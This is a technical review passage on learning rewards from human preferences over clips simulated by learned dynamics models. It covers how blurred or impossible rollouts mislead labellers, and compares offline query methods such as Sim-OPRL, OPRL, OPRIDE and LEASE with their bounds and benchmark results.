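People tend to work out what a damaged image is supposed to show. Rahtz and colleagues wrote rules to stop their contractors from doing this with apples. If an apple vanished as the agent approached, the contractor had to draw zero from then on. If it reappeared when the agent backed away, it counted as a new apple. An apple that was see-through or partly missing counted as absent if the contractor was unsure.

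Such rules make labels more consistent, but they also assign a reward to blurred images. The reward for looking at a bare wall was zero, well above the minimum that the contractors drew near an edge. If the model blurs the edge beyond recognition, the rule gives a dangerous position the same reward as a harmless one.

Users in the study by Kazantzidis and colleagues also relied on more than the picture. When they labelled single steps, they inferred the car's progress partly from the accelerator setting shown next to the frame. Their labels were therefore partly guesses about what the controls would have achieved in the actual game.

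In the version with potholes and other cars, the labeller also considered what would happen after the clip, and judged a clip worse if the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hit nothing before the end. Kazantzidis and colleagues think this made the trained car safer. A labeller who breaks the first premise can therefore improve the reward model if their guess about the real world is better than the dynamics model's prediction.

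### Rewards that the clip leaves out

In the itch-scratching task of Liu and colleagues, the reward depends on how close the robot gets to the itch and how hard it presses. The synthetic labeller could use the numerical force in the simulated state, but a person watching a video might not be able to tell a gentle press from a painful one. That person's answers would then reflect position alone, and the reward model could learn that force doesn't matter. Displaying the predicted force beside the clip would help the person judge it. Even if the prediction were wrong, the answer would be valid as long as the person judged the force displayed.

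An action can also have invisible consequences. In the apple arena with the red blocks, moving one block disturbed the reward signal for a single step, while moving the other disturbed it for the rest of the episode. The contractors' instructions did not distinguish between the two blocks.

An impossible state may not have a true reward. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, gives an example from the Shooter game. A bullet is about to hit a bullseye, which is worth 20 points, but the dynamics model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it and fails to account for the bullet in some places. It therefore predicts an image of a malformed explosion that the game could never produce. A reward function could give this image any value and still be accurate about every state that can occur. Talvitie suggests that 20 would be best for planning, because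 the image stands for a hit, but this interpretation is specific to one flawed model. A person asked about the image would also have to interpret it.

### Training on one kind of input and scoring another

A contractor drawing a reward curve sees a whole clip, but the reward model of Rahtz and colleagues receives one frame at a time. A single frame cannot show an apple being eaten, because the apple is there at one moment and gone at the next. Rahtz and colleagues concluded that their network was fundamentally unsuited to recognising this event. For the variant with three labels, they gave the network five frames at once.

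The reward model gets the same kind of image in training and in use, because the planner also scores decoded images. If someone used it to train an agent by trial and error in the actual arena, the reward model would instead receive camera images, which are sharper than anything in its training data. A network that has learned to treat a green smudge as a nearby apple might respond too weakly or too strongly to a clear image of an apple.

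### Judging the states or judging the plan

An answer to a preference query can be a judgement of the states on screen or of the plan, the sequence of actions that produced them. If the dynamics model is accurate, the distinction doesn't matter, because the plan would lead to those states in the real environment. If the model is wrong, the same answer can be right about the states and wrong about the plan.

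Suppose braking for the hairpin earns a return 2 higher than keeping full speed, because the fast car ends up on the grass. A labeller who watched both real outcomes would choose braking with probability sigmoid(2), or 88%. In the simulated clips, neither car leaves the road and the fast one gets further, so the return for braking is 1 lower than for keeping full speed. The same labeller now chooses braking with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27%.

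The faulty rollouts do more harm than a careless labeller would. If a labeller watching the real outcomes pressed the wrong button 20% of the time, braking would still win 73% of the comparisons, and more answers would make its advantage clearer. With the faulty rollouts, more answers strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

The usual training loss sums rewards over the states in the clip, so it treats the answer as a judgement of states. But many reward models also take the action as input, including those of Kazantzidis and colleagues and the one Liu and colleagues used for itch scratching. The hairpin clips differ both in how far the car gets and in whether it brakes, and either difference could explain the label, so a reward model that takes actions as input may learn that braking before a bend is bad. Liu and colleagues' maze models took only the state, and those of Rahtz and colleagues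 took only images, so they could not reward an action directly.

For planning inside a faulty model, a judgement of the plan is the better training target. Talvitie proved this for deterministic environments and for actions chosen without looking at the current state. Imagine the environment and the model running side by side with the same actions, and let s_t be the real state at step t and z_t the model's state. The error in the predicted return is then at most the sum over all steps of

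γ^(t−1) × the average of |r(s_t, a_t) − r̂(z_t, a_t)|,

where r is the true reward and r̂ the learned one. Talvitie calls this sum the hallucinated reward error. It can be zero even if the model gets every state wrong, provided that the rewards match. The more usual bound treats a wrong state as if it always produced the largest possible reward error.

Suppose grass is worth −1 and road +1. When the real car is on the grass but the simulated car is on the road, a reward model that scores the simulated state correctly outputs +1, which differs from the real reward by 2. A reward model that outputs −1 for that simulated state has no error. In Talvitie's experiments, training the reward model on states generated by the dynamics model could produce good plans even when the dynamics model was flawed. Reward models trained in the usual way could lead to catastrophic planning failures, and so could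 a "perfect" reward function.

The same approach could work for preferences if the labeller watched real recordings and the program attached the answers to simulations of the same actions. The labeller could then judge only what somebody had already done, which gives up the main advantage of simulation. The simulated states would also have to differ, because if the model predicts the same state after braking as after full speed, no single reward for that state can be right for both.

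### When the assumed labeller is wrong

Labellers may interpret the question differently. If half of them judge the states in the hairpin clips and half judge the plans, braking wins 57% of the comparisons. The reward model will then fit a gap of about +0.3, whereas it would fit −1 if all of them judged the states and +2 if all of them judged the plans.

Here the program's assumption about how people answer is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) studies such mistakes when a program infers a reward from demonstrations, and proves that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed human model can cause a large error in the reward. Under further assumptions, including that the logarithm of the human's policy is a concave function, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. In experiments with several biases and environments,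 and in an analysis of real human behaviour, the reward error fell as the assumed model became more accurate.

These results don't transfer directly to comparisons, but the Bradley–Terry formula has a similar weakness. A preference of 99% corresponds to a return gap of 4.6, and one of 99.9% to a gap of 6.9, so a change of 0.9 percentage points in the labeller's preference rate moves the fitted gap by 2.3. Near 50%, the same change moves it by less than 0.04. Small misunderstandings therefore distort the fitted gap most when one clip is clearly better, though they are unlikely to reverse the order of the clips in that case.

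### The shortcut through the wall

*RENEW* illustrates the problem with a maze. Two rollouts start in the same cell and reach the same goal, but one goes round a wall in 7 steps and the other passes straight through it in 3. A labeller asked which rollout is better at the task may choose the faster one. *RENEW* concludes that such answers can reinforce model exploitation, in which a planner or policy gains high predicted reward through transitions that the dynamics model gets wrong. The argument rests on this example, and the experiments don't measure how often people would choose the faster rollout or what reward would result.

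If the labeller only wants to reach the goal quickly, preferring the clip that arrives earlier is the correct answer for the states shown. To see what a reward model could learn from this answer, suppose both clips last 7 steps, so the fast agent waits at the goal for the last four. Suppose also that the reward model is a table with one entry per state–action pair, all starting at zero.

Training on this answer raises the learned reward for each pair on the fast route by one unit, lowers it for each pair on the slow route by one unit, and raises it for waiting at the goal by four, because that pair occurs four times. Longer training on the same answer multiplies these values by the same factor. One of the raised pairs is "in the starting cell, move into the wall". In the actual maze this action leaves the agent where it is, so the agent can repeat it and collect a unit of reward every time.

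A planner with the correct dynamics and a horizon of H steps now has two main options. Pushing against the wall earns H units, and walking round it earns −7 + 4(H − 7), which is larger only if H is at least 12. If the reward table has one entry per state, pushing earns nothing, because the starting cell appears once in each clip and the changes to its entry cancel. Walking round then earns −6 + 4(H − 7), which is larger if H is at least 9. The next table compares these minimum horizons with the one for the true reward, taken as −1 for every step before the goal.

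| Reward that the planner uses | Horizon needed to walk round, correct dynamics | Faulty dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8 steps | The agent never walks round |
| Fitted to states | 9 steps | The agent never walks round |
| Fitted to state–action pairs | 12 steps | The agent never walks round |

With the faulty dynamics, the planner predicts that the agent can go through the wall. The agent pushes against it, replans from the same cell and pushes again. This happens even with the true reward, so better labels would not prevent it. In this example, most of the harm comes from planning with the faulty dynamics.

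The harm in the reward model is smaller but can last longer. If an engineer repairs the dynamics model but keeps the reward model fitted to state–action pairs, a planner with a 10-step horizon would still push against the wall, whereas with the true reward it would walk round. The labeller could not have seen this problem in simulated queries from the faulty model, because in that model every push gets through the wall. A neural network would generalise the learned values to similar states and actions, so the effect could be larger or smaller than with a tabular reward model.

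### Separating the two kinds of harm in experiments

The closest experiment is Liu and colleagues' maze task. Their synthetic labeller preferred trajectories that reached the far right wall and then the top right corner. As described, this criterion does not penalise passing through a wall, so the labeller could have preferred a rollout that did so. After 30 rollouts in the preference phase, the agent that knew its coordinates still reached the goal in all 16 test runs. Either the dynamics model rarely let the agent through walls or the crossings did little harm. The reward model in this task took only states as input, which is the safer choice in the example above.

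Kazantzidis and colleagues' test with poor dynamics models combines both kinds of harm, because they used each model both to generate the clips and to plan the drive. They attribute the failure with 10 recorded episodes to planning. An experiment could separate the two harms by fitting a reward to clips from the poor model and then planning with the good one. But their reward model takes latent states as input, and separately trained encoders produce different kinds of latent state, so a reward model trained with one dynamics model can't be used directly with another. A reward model that takes images, like that of Rahtz and colleagues, would make the experiment easier, although the two dynamics models' images would still differ slightly.

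### Wasted queries and missing hazards

An inaccurate model also wastes the labeller's time. In Kazantzidis and colleagues' study, the two labellers both skipped 172 of the 600 queries they shared, in some cases because of hallucinated images. Hallucinations were also one reason the number of queries rose from 500 in the ordinary racing game to 1,000 with potholes and 1,500 with potholes and other cars.

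Optimising the clips can increase the waste. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues first got clips that nobody could understand, even with a high weight on realism. They fixed this by starting each clip from a recorded state and limiting the optimiser to next states that the dynamics model produced.

A label on an impossible state can be useful if the agent plans with the same faulty model, because its planner will encounter such states and need rewards for them. The label is of little use if the agent learns in the real environment or plans with a better model. Even when labeled correctly, simulated clips aren't necessarily better than real ones. On digit and navigation tasks, Reddy and colleagues found that reward models trained on real trajectories did as well as those trained on hypothetical ones, or better, when the training and test conditions were the same.

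Missing hazards are harder to notice than garbled clips. Suppose a car that enters the hairpin at full speed leaves the road 90% of the time, but the model gives this a probability of 1%. In 50 simulated clips of the manoeuvre, the labeller will see an average of 0.5 crashes instead of 45. The labeller will approve of nearly all the clips, and the answers won't reveal that crashes are missing. Choosing the clips on which the reward networks disagree doesn't help if the model cannot generate the crash.

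*RENEW* mentions a real accident in which a robotaxi's software failed to model a pedestrian trapped under the car, and the car drove on, dragging them. If a dynamics model can't represent somebody under the car, it can't produce a clip of this for a labeller to reject. The labeller may still have rejected clips of the moments before, when the person was in front of the car. The apple-collecting agent learned to stay away from an edge in this way, without any recordings of falls.

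Testing the reward model on more simulated clips will not reveal a missing hazard either, because the test clips omit it too. Rahtz and colleagues give a related reason why their reward models' test error was a poor guide to the agent's performance. The clips didn't necessarily cover the states the agent would visit when deployed.

### Why synthetic labellers can hide these problems

A synthetic labeller that computes rewards from the simulated state satisfies the premises of the validity argument by construction. It bases its labels only on that state, its reward depends on nothing else, and the reward model can take the same state as input. An experiment with such a labeller therefore can't show whether the premises would hold for a person watching a video.

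Kazantzidis and colleagues ruled out simulated answers in their setting because the scoring function of Car Racing cannot score a simulated rollout. Their version of the game gives 10 points for each new patch of track and takes away 1 for driving on the grass or kerb. To calculate this score, the function needs the car's position and the patches it has touched, which the game tracks. A simulated rollout contains only latent states and the blurred pictures decoded from them.

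The 2019 ReQueST experiments used learned substitutes to avoid this problem. According to Kazantzidis and colleagues, the simulated user in Car Racing was a reward model trained on many expert and random recordings. For handwritten digits, Reddy and colleagues used a classifier that gives an image the label of the most similar examples in its data. Both programs label any input, however strange, so the classifier returns a digit even for an image that a person might call unreadable.

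| Study | Who answered | Basis of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Programs | Map position, similar digits, or a learned reward model |
| Liu and colleagues | Programs | Hand-written reward functions |
| *RENEW* | A program | Distance from the true next state |
| Rahtz and colleagues | Contractors | Decoded images |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | Two people | Decoded images, with control settings for single-step labels |

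All the ReQueST results from 2019 and all the MoP-RL results therefore depend on synthetic labellers. Liu and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the absence of mistaken answers. Because the competing methods had the same kind of labeller, the comparisons are still useful for judging which clips to choose and how well the agents plan. They are much less useful for estimating how many answers a person would need to give, or how often that person would misread a clip.

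The choice of program for the synthetic labeller can also hide the reversed preference at the hairpin. A program that adds up rewards over the simulated states would choose braking 27% of the time, like the person watching the clips. A program that runs both action sequences in the actual environment and compares the real returns would choose braking 88% of the time, and the experiment would then look as if the faulty dynamics had done no harm to the labels. The program in *RENEW* answers questions about realism, but it has a similar advantage because it compares each predicted transition with the true one, which a person watching the clip never sees.

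## Pessimism about the model: querying from a fixed dataset

The labeller need not see the misleading clip of the hairpin. If several dynamics networks make different predictions about whether the car will stay on the road, the program can lower the score of the full-speed plan and simulate something else. Pessimism means scoring plans by a cautious estimate that drops where the models' predictions are uncertain. It matters most in the offline case, where the program has a fixed set of recordings and can't act in the environment to find out which network is right. It can send a labeller only a limited number of queries, and the aim is to get close to the best policy with as few answers as possible.

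### Queries on recorded segments

OPRL, by Shin and colleagues, takes its clips from recorded segments, so it needs no dynamics model to make them. It fits an ensemble of reward networks to the answers for a few random pairs of clips, then repeatedly asks about the pair on which the networks disagree most. After the last query, it assigns a learned reward to every recorded transition and trains a policy on the recordings alone, using offline reinforcement learning.

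The policy can do things that the recordings rarely show. In one test, the recordings came from a cart with a pole hinged to it. The cart moved at random, and the pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 of 200 steps. The trained policy balanced it for 111. Six people used OPRL to teach an agent a goal location in a maze. The best version scored 122.6, compared with 134.6 for an agent trained on the true reward.

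Shin and colleagues also found that an offline agent can do well with hardly any reward information. On one set of recordings of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the agent scored 4,096 with the true rewards and 3,984 with every reward replaced by the average. Many offline algorithms stay close to the recorded behaviour, so good recordings produce a good policy almost regardless of the reward. A high score on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method has learned what the labeller wants.

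OPRL is confined to recorded behaviour, and it can also waste queries. Its reward networks may disagree most about two kinds of bad driving, neither of which the finished agent would choose. The answer to a query comparing them would then improve the reward model without changing the policy.

### Sim-OPRL step by step

Pace and colleagues proposed Sim-OPRL, which asks about simulated rollouts of policies that could still turn out to be the best. The practical version works as follows:

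1. Fit five dynamics networks to different random resamplings of the recordings. For each state and action, find the two networks whose predicted distributions differ most, add up the absolute differences in probability, and multiply by R_max, the largest possible return. This is the dynamics uncertainty u_T(s, a).
2. Fit five reward networks to the answers collected so far.
3. For each reward network r̂ᵢ, train a policy inside the averaged dynamics model to maximise the sum of r̂ᵢ(s, a) − λ_T u_T(s, a), where the constant λ_T sets the degree of caution.
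4. Simulate ten rollouts of each of these policies. Pick the pair of rollouts for which two reward networks' predicted preference probabilities are furthest apart.
5. Ask the labeller about this pair, add the answer to the data and return to step 2.
6. When the query budget runs out, train a final policy to maximise the sum of r̂ − λ_R u_R − λ_T u_T. Here r̂ is the average of the reward networks, u_R is the largest difference between two of them, and λ_R is a second caution constant.

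To save computation, Pace and colleagues put several queries to the labeller before each refit, 4 in the smallest environments and 100 in the largest.

In the hairpin example, suppose the largest possible return is 12, and the averaged model predicts a return of 10 for full speed and 9 for braking. One dynamics network gives the fast car a 90% chance of staying on the road and another gives it 40%. Their probabilities differ by 0.5 for staying on and 0.5 for leaving, which sum to 1.0, so u_T is 1.0 × 12 = 12. With λ_T = 0.5, the penalty is 6, and the fast plan's score falls from 10 to 4. If the networks agree about braking, its score stays at 9, so a policy trained on these scores will brake, and the labeller will never see the misleading clip.

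Now suppose that every recording shows gentle bends and the networks all predict that the fast car has a 97% to 99% chance of staying on. The largest difference is then 0.04, the penalty is 0.24, and full speed still scores highest, at 9.76. The labeller sees the clip and prefers it, just as without pessimism, because the penalty helps only where the networks disagree.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about dynamics

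Sim-OPRL seeks out pairs of rollouts on which its reward networks disagree, but avoids rollouts on which its dynamics models disagree. The labeller can settle a disagreement about the reward but not one about the dynamics, since the labeller does not know where the car would really have gone and nobody can drive it to find out. A query about a rollout with uncertain dynamics would also use part of the query budget on a plan that the final policy has to avoid anyway.

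An agent that can act in its environment can reduce its uncertainty by collecting new data. PbOP, the online method that Pace and colleagues used for comparison, therefore adds a bonus for uncertain dynamics where Sim-OPRL subtracts a penalty. PbOP then carries out the plan in the real environment and adds the outcome to its training data.

The final policy is cautious about both kinds of uncertainty because no queries remain. Pace and colleagues proved that if u_T and u_R are at least as large as the models' actual errors, a policy's cautious score is never higher than its true return. A policy with a cautious score of 8 will then earn at least 8 on average in the real environment.

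Pessimism also leaves gaps in the reward model. The labeller isn't asked about places that every candidate policy avoids, so the learned reward there is a guess. This does little harm while the penalty keeps the agent away. But if engineers later add recordings of hairpins, the dynamics penalty there will shrink, and the agent may start entering them because of that guess. When engineers add recordings, they should therefore also query the labeller about the places those recordings cover.

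### The suboptimality bound

Pace and colleagues bound the gap between the best policy's return and the learned policy's return in the real environment. With high probability,

gap ≤ ε_T + ε_R, where

ε_T = H · R_max · C_T · √(c₁/N_o) and ε_R = 2κ · √(c₂/N_p).

The transition term, ε_T, comes from errors in the dynamics model. N_o is the number of recorded transitions. C_T measures coverage by comparing the model's error on the best policy's states and actions with its error on the recordings, so it is large if the recordings seldom show what the best policy does. R_max is the return of a whole trajectory, which grows with the horizon if each step has a fixed maximum reward. In that case, ε_T grows with H², like the older bounds on rollout error.

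The reward term, ε_R, depends on N_p, the number of queries. The quantities c₁ and c₂ contain logarithms that grow with the size of the model classes and with the required confidence. Apart from these logarithms, quadrupling the number of recordings halves the first term, and quadrupling the number of queries halves the second.

The factor κ reflects how little a comparison reveals when one clip is much better than the other. If a clip's return is higher by 10, almost every labeller chooses it, as they would if it were higher by 12, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference. κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(x), where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid and x is any return difference from −R_max to R_max. It is about 5 for R_max = 1, 150 for R_max = 5, and 22,000 for R_max = 10. Because κ grows exponentially with R_max, the bound is useless for predicting how many queries a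 long task needs. It is more useful for comparing OPRL with Sim-OPRL, since κ appears in the bounds for both.

### Why simulation removes a coverage factor

For OPRL, Pace and colleagues derived the same transition term but a reward term of

2ακC_R · √(c₂/N_p).

The factor α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for pairs chosen by disagreement. C_R, a second coverage factor, is the ratio of the reward networks' disagreement about pairs that include the best policy's behaviour to their disagreement about recorded pairs. Suppose the predicted preference probabilities differ by 0.4 on average for the first kind of pair and by 0.05 for the second. C_R is then 8, and with random pairs the bound requires 8² = 64 times as many queries as it would if C_R were 1.

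Sim-OPRL avoids this factor by querying rollouts from candidate policies that could be optimal. If the true reward function lies within the range allowed by the reward models, these candidates include the best policy under the cautious dynamics model. In the theoretical version, the program picks the two candidates whose rollouts produce the greatest disagreement among the reward models. Disagreement about the best candidate can't exceed this maximum, so the ratio is at most 1. The coverage of the dynamics data still matters because C_T remains in the transition term.

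Later theory suggests that the advantage may be smaller than this comparison implies. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes coverage of whole trajectories as essential when an agent learns from recorded preferences. This is a demanding condition. If a task has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, the actions don't affect the next state, and the recorded actions are random, then each correct action appears in half of the recordings, but the complete correct sequence appears in only about one in a million.

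Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a guarantee for recorded preferences that requires coverage only of individual states and actions. This coverage factor is 2 in the 20-step task. Their algorithm is also pessimistic, and they assume that the return is a sum of single-step rewards. Earlier analyses allowed the return to be any function of the whole trajectory, which probably explains part of the difference. Learning from recorded pairs may therefore take far fewer answers than a large C_R suggests, although Ren and Xie's bound still requires 16 times as many trajectories when the horizon doubles.

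### Why more answers cannot repair the dynamics

ε_T doesn't depend on the number of queries, so more labelling can't reduce it. For a target gap of ε, the answers have to bring the reward term down to ε − ε_T, which takes on the order of 1/(ε − ε_T)² queries. The table shows this for a target gap of 20 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Gap due to the dynamics model | Gap left for the reward | Queries, relative to a perfect dynamics model |
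|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 15 | 5 | 16 |
| 19 | 1 | 400 |

Raising the model's share from 5 to 15 therefore requires nine times as many queries, and at a share of 20, no number of queries is enough for the bound to guarantee the target. Reducing the share from 15 to 5 takes about nine times as many recorded transitions, because ε_T is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Whether queries or transitions are easier to get depends on the task. A driving company may have plenty of unused recordings, whereas a hospital can't get records from nine times as many patients.

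The learned policy can still do better than the bound by luck. Pace and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 0.8 and 0.4. The dynamics model is very uncertain about the better action, so a cautious planner that knows the true reward picks the worse one. When the reward is uncertain too, both actions have a cautious score of 0, and the planner may break the tie in favour of the better one. If it does, the two errors cancel and the agent does better than it would have with the true reward.

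### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the model can represent the true dynamics. Suppose the driving model doesn't receive road wetness as an input. With more recordings, its networks will agree on an average grip that is wrong on both wet and dry roads. The error remains after the disagreement disappears, so the cautious score can be higher than the true return.

The uncertainty must also be calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics and the true reward lie within the estimated range. The theory gives a formula for the width of that range, but Pace and colleagues say that nobody can compute the exact width in practice. They set the caution constants by hand, with λ_T = 0.5 and λ_R = 0.1 in two small environments and both at 1 in a medical one. If the constants are too small, the planner can exploit the model's errors, and if they are too large, it rejects good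 plans merely because they are unusual. An engineer who can't test the policy in the real environment has no simple way to tell which has happened.

Finally, the labeller must answer according to the true reward of the rollout shown, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. If people fill in what a blurred clip leaves out or judge the plan instead of the states, the reward term is no longer guaranteed to shrink towards zero as answers accumulate. The formula also adds up rewards, so a good moment can make up for a bad one. A labeller might instead approve of a drive only if nothing goes wrong at any step. Ren and Xie proved that learning such an all-or-nothing goal from recorded outcomes can take on the order of 2^H trajectories, or about a million when H is 20 steps, even with good coverage and no randomness.

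### Queries needed in five environments

Pace and colleagues counted how many queries each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy. The figures are averages over six runs.

| Environment | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | PbOP (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star MDP | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Gridworld | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
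| HalfCheetah, random recordings | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis simulator | Not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

According to an appendix, the labels came from each environment's true reward function, so no person judged a rollout. In the sepsis simulator, the reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death. A program can compute this from a few simulated variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure. A clinician comparing rollouts would also have to judge whether the patient's course made sense.

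The Star MDP shows the mechanism most clearly but is the least informative about how much Sim-OPRL typically reduces the number of queries. It has five states, and every recorded trajectory passes through the one with a negative reward. Comparing two recordings therefore reveals little about how bad that state is, whereas Sim-OPRL can simulate a path that avoids it. In the next three environments, Sim-OPRL needed about a quarter to a third fewer queries than the better version of OPRL.

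The 65% saving in the sepsis simulator is the most impressive result, because the environment has 1,440 states and eight treatment combinations. But the recordings were favourable, because the 10,000 episodes came from a near-optimal policy with 10% noise, so they covered good treatment well and included some variety.

OPRL was also at a disadvantage because Pace and colleagues restricted its search to limit computation. For each query, it chose the most uncertain of 45 candidate pairs rather than the most uncertain pair in the whole dataset. A wider search might have narrowed the gap, though it might also have found more disagreements about behaviour that doesn't matter.

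With a fixed budget of 30 queries on HalfCheetah, the difference between the two methods was smaller. With random recordings, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and OPRL's uncertainty version scored 47, a difference well within the variation between runs. With a mixture of medium and expert recordings, they scored 80 and 72. Better recordings helped every method. The HalfCheetah datasets are a poor test of reward learning. In Shin and colleagues' check with uninformative rewards, the random recordings only just reached the threshold for a useful test, and the medium and mixed recordings fell below it. That check used a different learning algorithm, so it doesn't settle how much the reward mattered to Sim-OPRL.

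PbOP needed a third as many queries as Sim-OPRL in the sepsis simulator. It could try treatments on simulated patients and improve its dynamics model as it went, which an offline method can't do.

### Removing the pessimism and shrinking the dataset

Pace and colleagues removed parts of Sim-OPRL one at a time in the Star MDP to see which mattered. Removing pessimism from the final policy lowered the return because the agent headed for a state that the dataset didn't show how to reach. Removing it only from the simulated rollouts also lowered the return, because the program used queries on regions where its predictions were unreliable. Learning was also less efficient when the program chose any two candidate policies instead of the two that caused the most disagreement.

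They then varied the number and quality of the recorded trajectories. With few trajectories, the number of queries needed rose steeply, as the formula predicts. Methods generally needed fewer queries when the recordings were close to optimal, but recordings of only the best policy were a problem. These all showed the same sequence of states and actions, so neither the dynamics model nor the reward model could learn what would happen otherwise.

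These results support using pessimism both when choosing queries and when training the final policy. But they come from a problem with five states and three steps, in which the ensemble's disagreement correctly identifies the missing state.

### Better selection without simulation

Sim-OPRL differs from OPRL in using simulated clips and in choosing queries whose answers could change the policy, rather than queries whose answers would only reduce uncertainty about the reward. Comparing the two methods can't show how much each change contributes.

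*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes only the second change. Its queries compare recorded segments. To choose them, the method trains a value function for each reward network to estimate future rewards, then picks the pair for which these functions differ most in how much better they rate one segment than the other. To limit overestimation, it gives future rewards less weight wherever the value estimates vary widely.

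With ten queries per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks and OPRL averaged 30.4. On six mazes for a four-legged robot, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and OPRL averaged 27.1. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues kept the reduced weight on uncertain future rewards and changed only how the program picked pairs. On a task in which the arm inserts a peg, the score was 13.8 with random pairs, 9.7 with pairs chosen by reward disagreement, and 79.0 with OPRIDE's pairs.

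Some of these scores also need careful interpretation. On a pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but an agent trained with every reward set to zero scored 57.5. OPRL scored 10.6 on the same task, so using ten answers to badly chosen queries was worse than using none. Better selection did produce large gains on the peg task and several others. OPRIDE's experiments didn't include Sim-OPRL, so they don't show whether simulated clips would add anything when the program already selects recorded pairs this well.

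Simulation should help most when the recordings contain the right pieces of behaviour but no pair that isolates the labeller's preference, as in the Star MDP. When the recordings are varied, OPRIDE's approach has the advantage that every clip is real. Its error bound has separate terms for dataset size and number of queries, so more answers can't make up for poor recordings with OPRIDE either.

*Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) introduces BRIDGE, which narrows the set of candidate policies in another way. It first learns a policy that imitates an expert's recorded demonstrations, then uses preference queries to choose among policies that behave similarly. The permitted distance from the imitation policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. This suits tasks with good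 experts, but the preference stage is online, so the agent has to act while it learns.

The algorithms with the best guarantees are often impractical. Sim-OPRL's theoretical version searches over all plausible rewards and dynamics, and its practical version instead uses five reward networks, five dynamics networks and a hand-set penalty. In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) say that existing offline methods tend either to require intractable optimisation or to train unstably, and they propose a simpler algorithm for learning from preferences already collected.

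### Letting the reward model label simulated pairs

A program can also generate simulated pairs and label them itself. *LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which comes from a different group than MoP-RL, first trains three reward networks on 100 labelled pairs of recorded segments. The current policy then produces rollouts in a learned dynamics model, and the reward networks label pairs of these rollouts. The program keeps a pair only if the average predicted probability of the chosen label is above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.95 and the three networks' predictions are close. It then retrains the reward networks on the original and new labels.

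LEASE keeps the pairs on which the reward networks already agree, whereas Sim-OPRL sends a person the pairs on which they disagree most. The machine labels can make the reward model more consistent in states that the 100 recorded pairs didn't cover, provided that its initial predictions there are mostly right, but the labels add no information about what the person wants.

The next table gives average scores for simulated running robots and a simulated robot hand. CQL and IQL are two standard offline learning algorithms. The original labels came from people for the running tasks and from the true reward for the hand tasks.

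| Tasks and algorithm | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels plus machine-labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, CQL | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| Running, IQL | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

In three of the four rows, LEASE recovered more than half of what was lost by using 100 labels instead of 2,000. The exception was the row for running with IQL. On HalfCheetah with medium and expert recordings, that version scored 60.2, compared with 91.0 for the full set of labels. Liu, Li and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of expert recordings, which also restricts the rollouts.

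The running results are weak evidence for the machine labels, because uninformative rewards did well on several of the same datasets in Shin and colleagues' check. On HalfCheetah with medium recordings, CQL scored about 43.5 with all three reward models. Cutting the original labels from 100 to 20 also lowered LEASE's average on the running tasks by less than one point.

Screening the pairs matters more for the reward model than the gain in label accuracy suggests. On three hand tasks, screening raised the share of correct machine labels from 85.4% to 87.4%. In two running tasks, the predictions of a reward model trained without screening fell in a narrow range and were less accurate than those of a model trained on the 100 labels alone. The error bound for LEASE includes the share of wrong machine labels multiplied by the largest possible loss, and generating more pairs doesn't reduce that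 product.

The screening checks only the reward networks, not the dynamics. Given the misleading hairpin clips, the reward networks may all predict with high confidence that the faster car is better, and LEASE would then train on that label even though no person had seen the pair. The harm is limited because LEASE trains its policy on recorded transitions with an offline algorithm that discourages unrecorded actions.

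## Whether people can spot unreal rollouts, and using their answers to correct the model

In *RENEW*, Logan Bhamidipaty and two colleagues propose that labellers help correct doubtful rollouts by pointing out what could not happen. A cautious planner would instead keep these rollouts away from labellers. They argue that people need expertise to demonstrate correct behaviour but not to spot an object passing through a wall, since even infants expect objects to be solid and to go on existing. They limit the claim to such gross errors and don't expect labellers to correct a model of fluids or heat.

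An unnoticed error in a simulated rollout can reverse a labeller's preference. If people do notice such errors, ordinary preference queries are also safer, because a labeller can skip a clip that is plainly unreal.

### Gross errors in generated video

The most direct test is in *Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the first frame and a caption of real clips showing simple physical processes, such as pouring or cutting. They then selected generated clips with clear physical glitches and mixed them with an equal number of real ones. Sixteen untrained viewers made over 12,000 judgements of whether a clip looked physically realistic.

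The score is the percentage of real clips that viewers called realistic minus the percentage of generated clips they called realistic. Depending on the generator, it was between 25 and 37 points for scenes filmed from outside and between 48 and 62 for first-person views. With equal numbers of real and generated clips, viewers were right about 62% to 69% of the time for outside views and 74% to 81% for first-person views, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that untrained people reliably detect glitches. That seems too strong for the outside views, because every generated clip contained an error that the researchers had considered clear. However, the instructions lowered the score somewhat, because they told viewers to call a clip realistic unless they saw a definite glitch.

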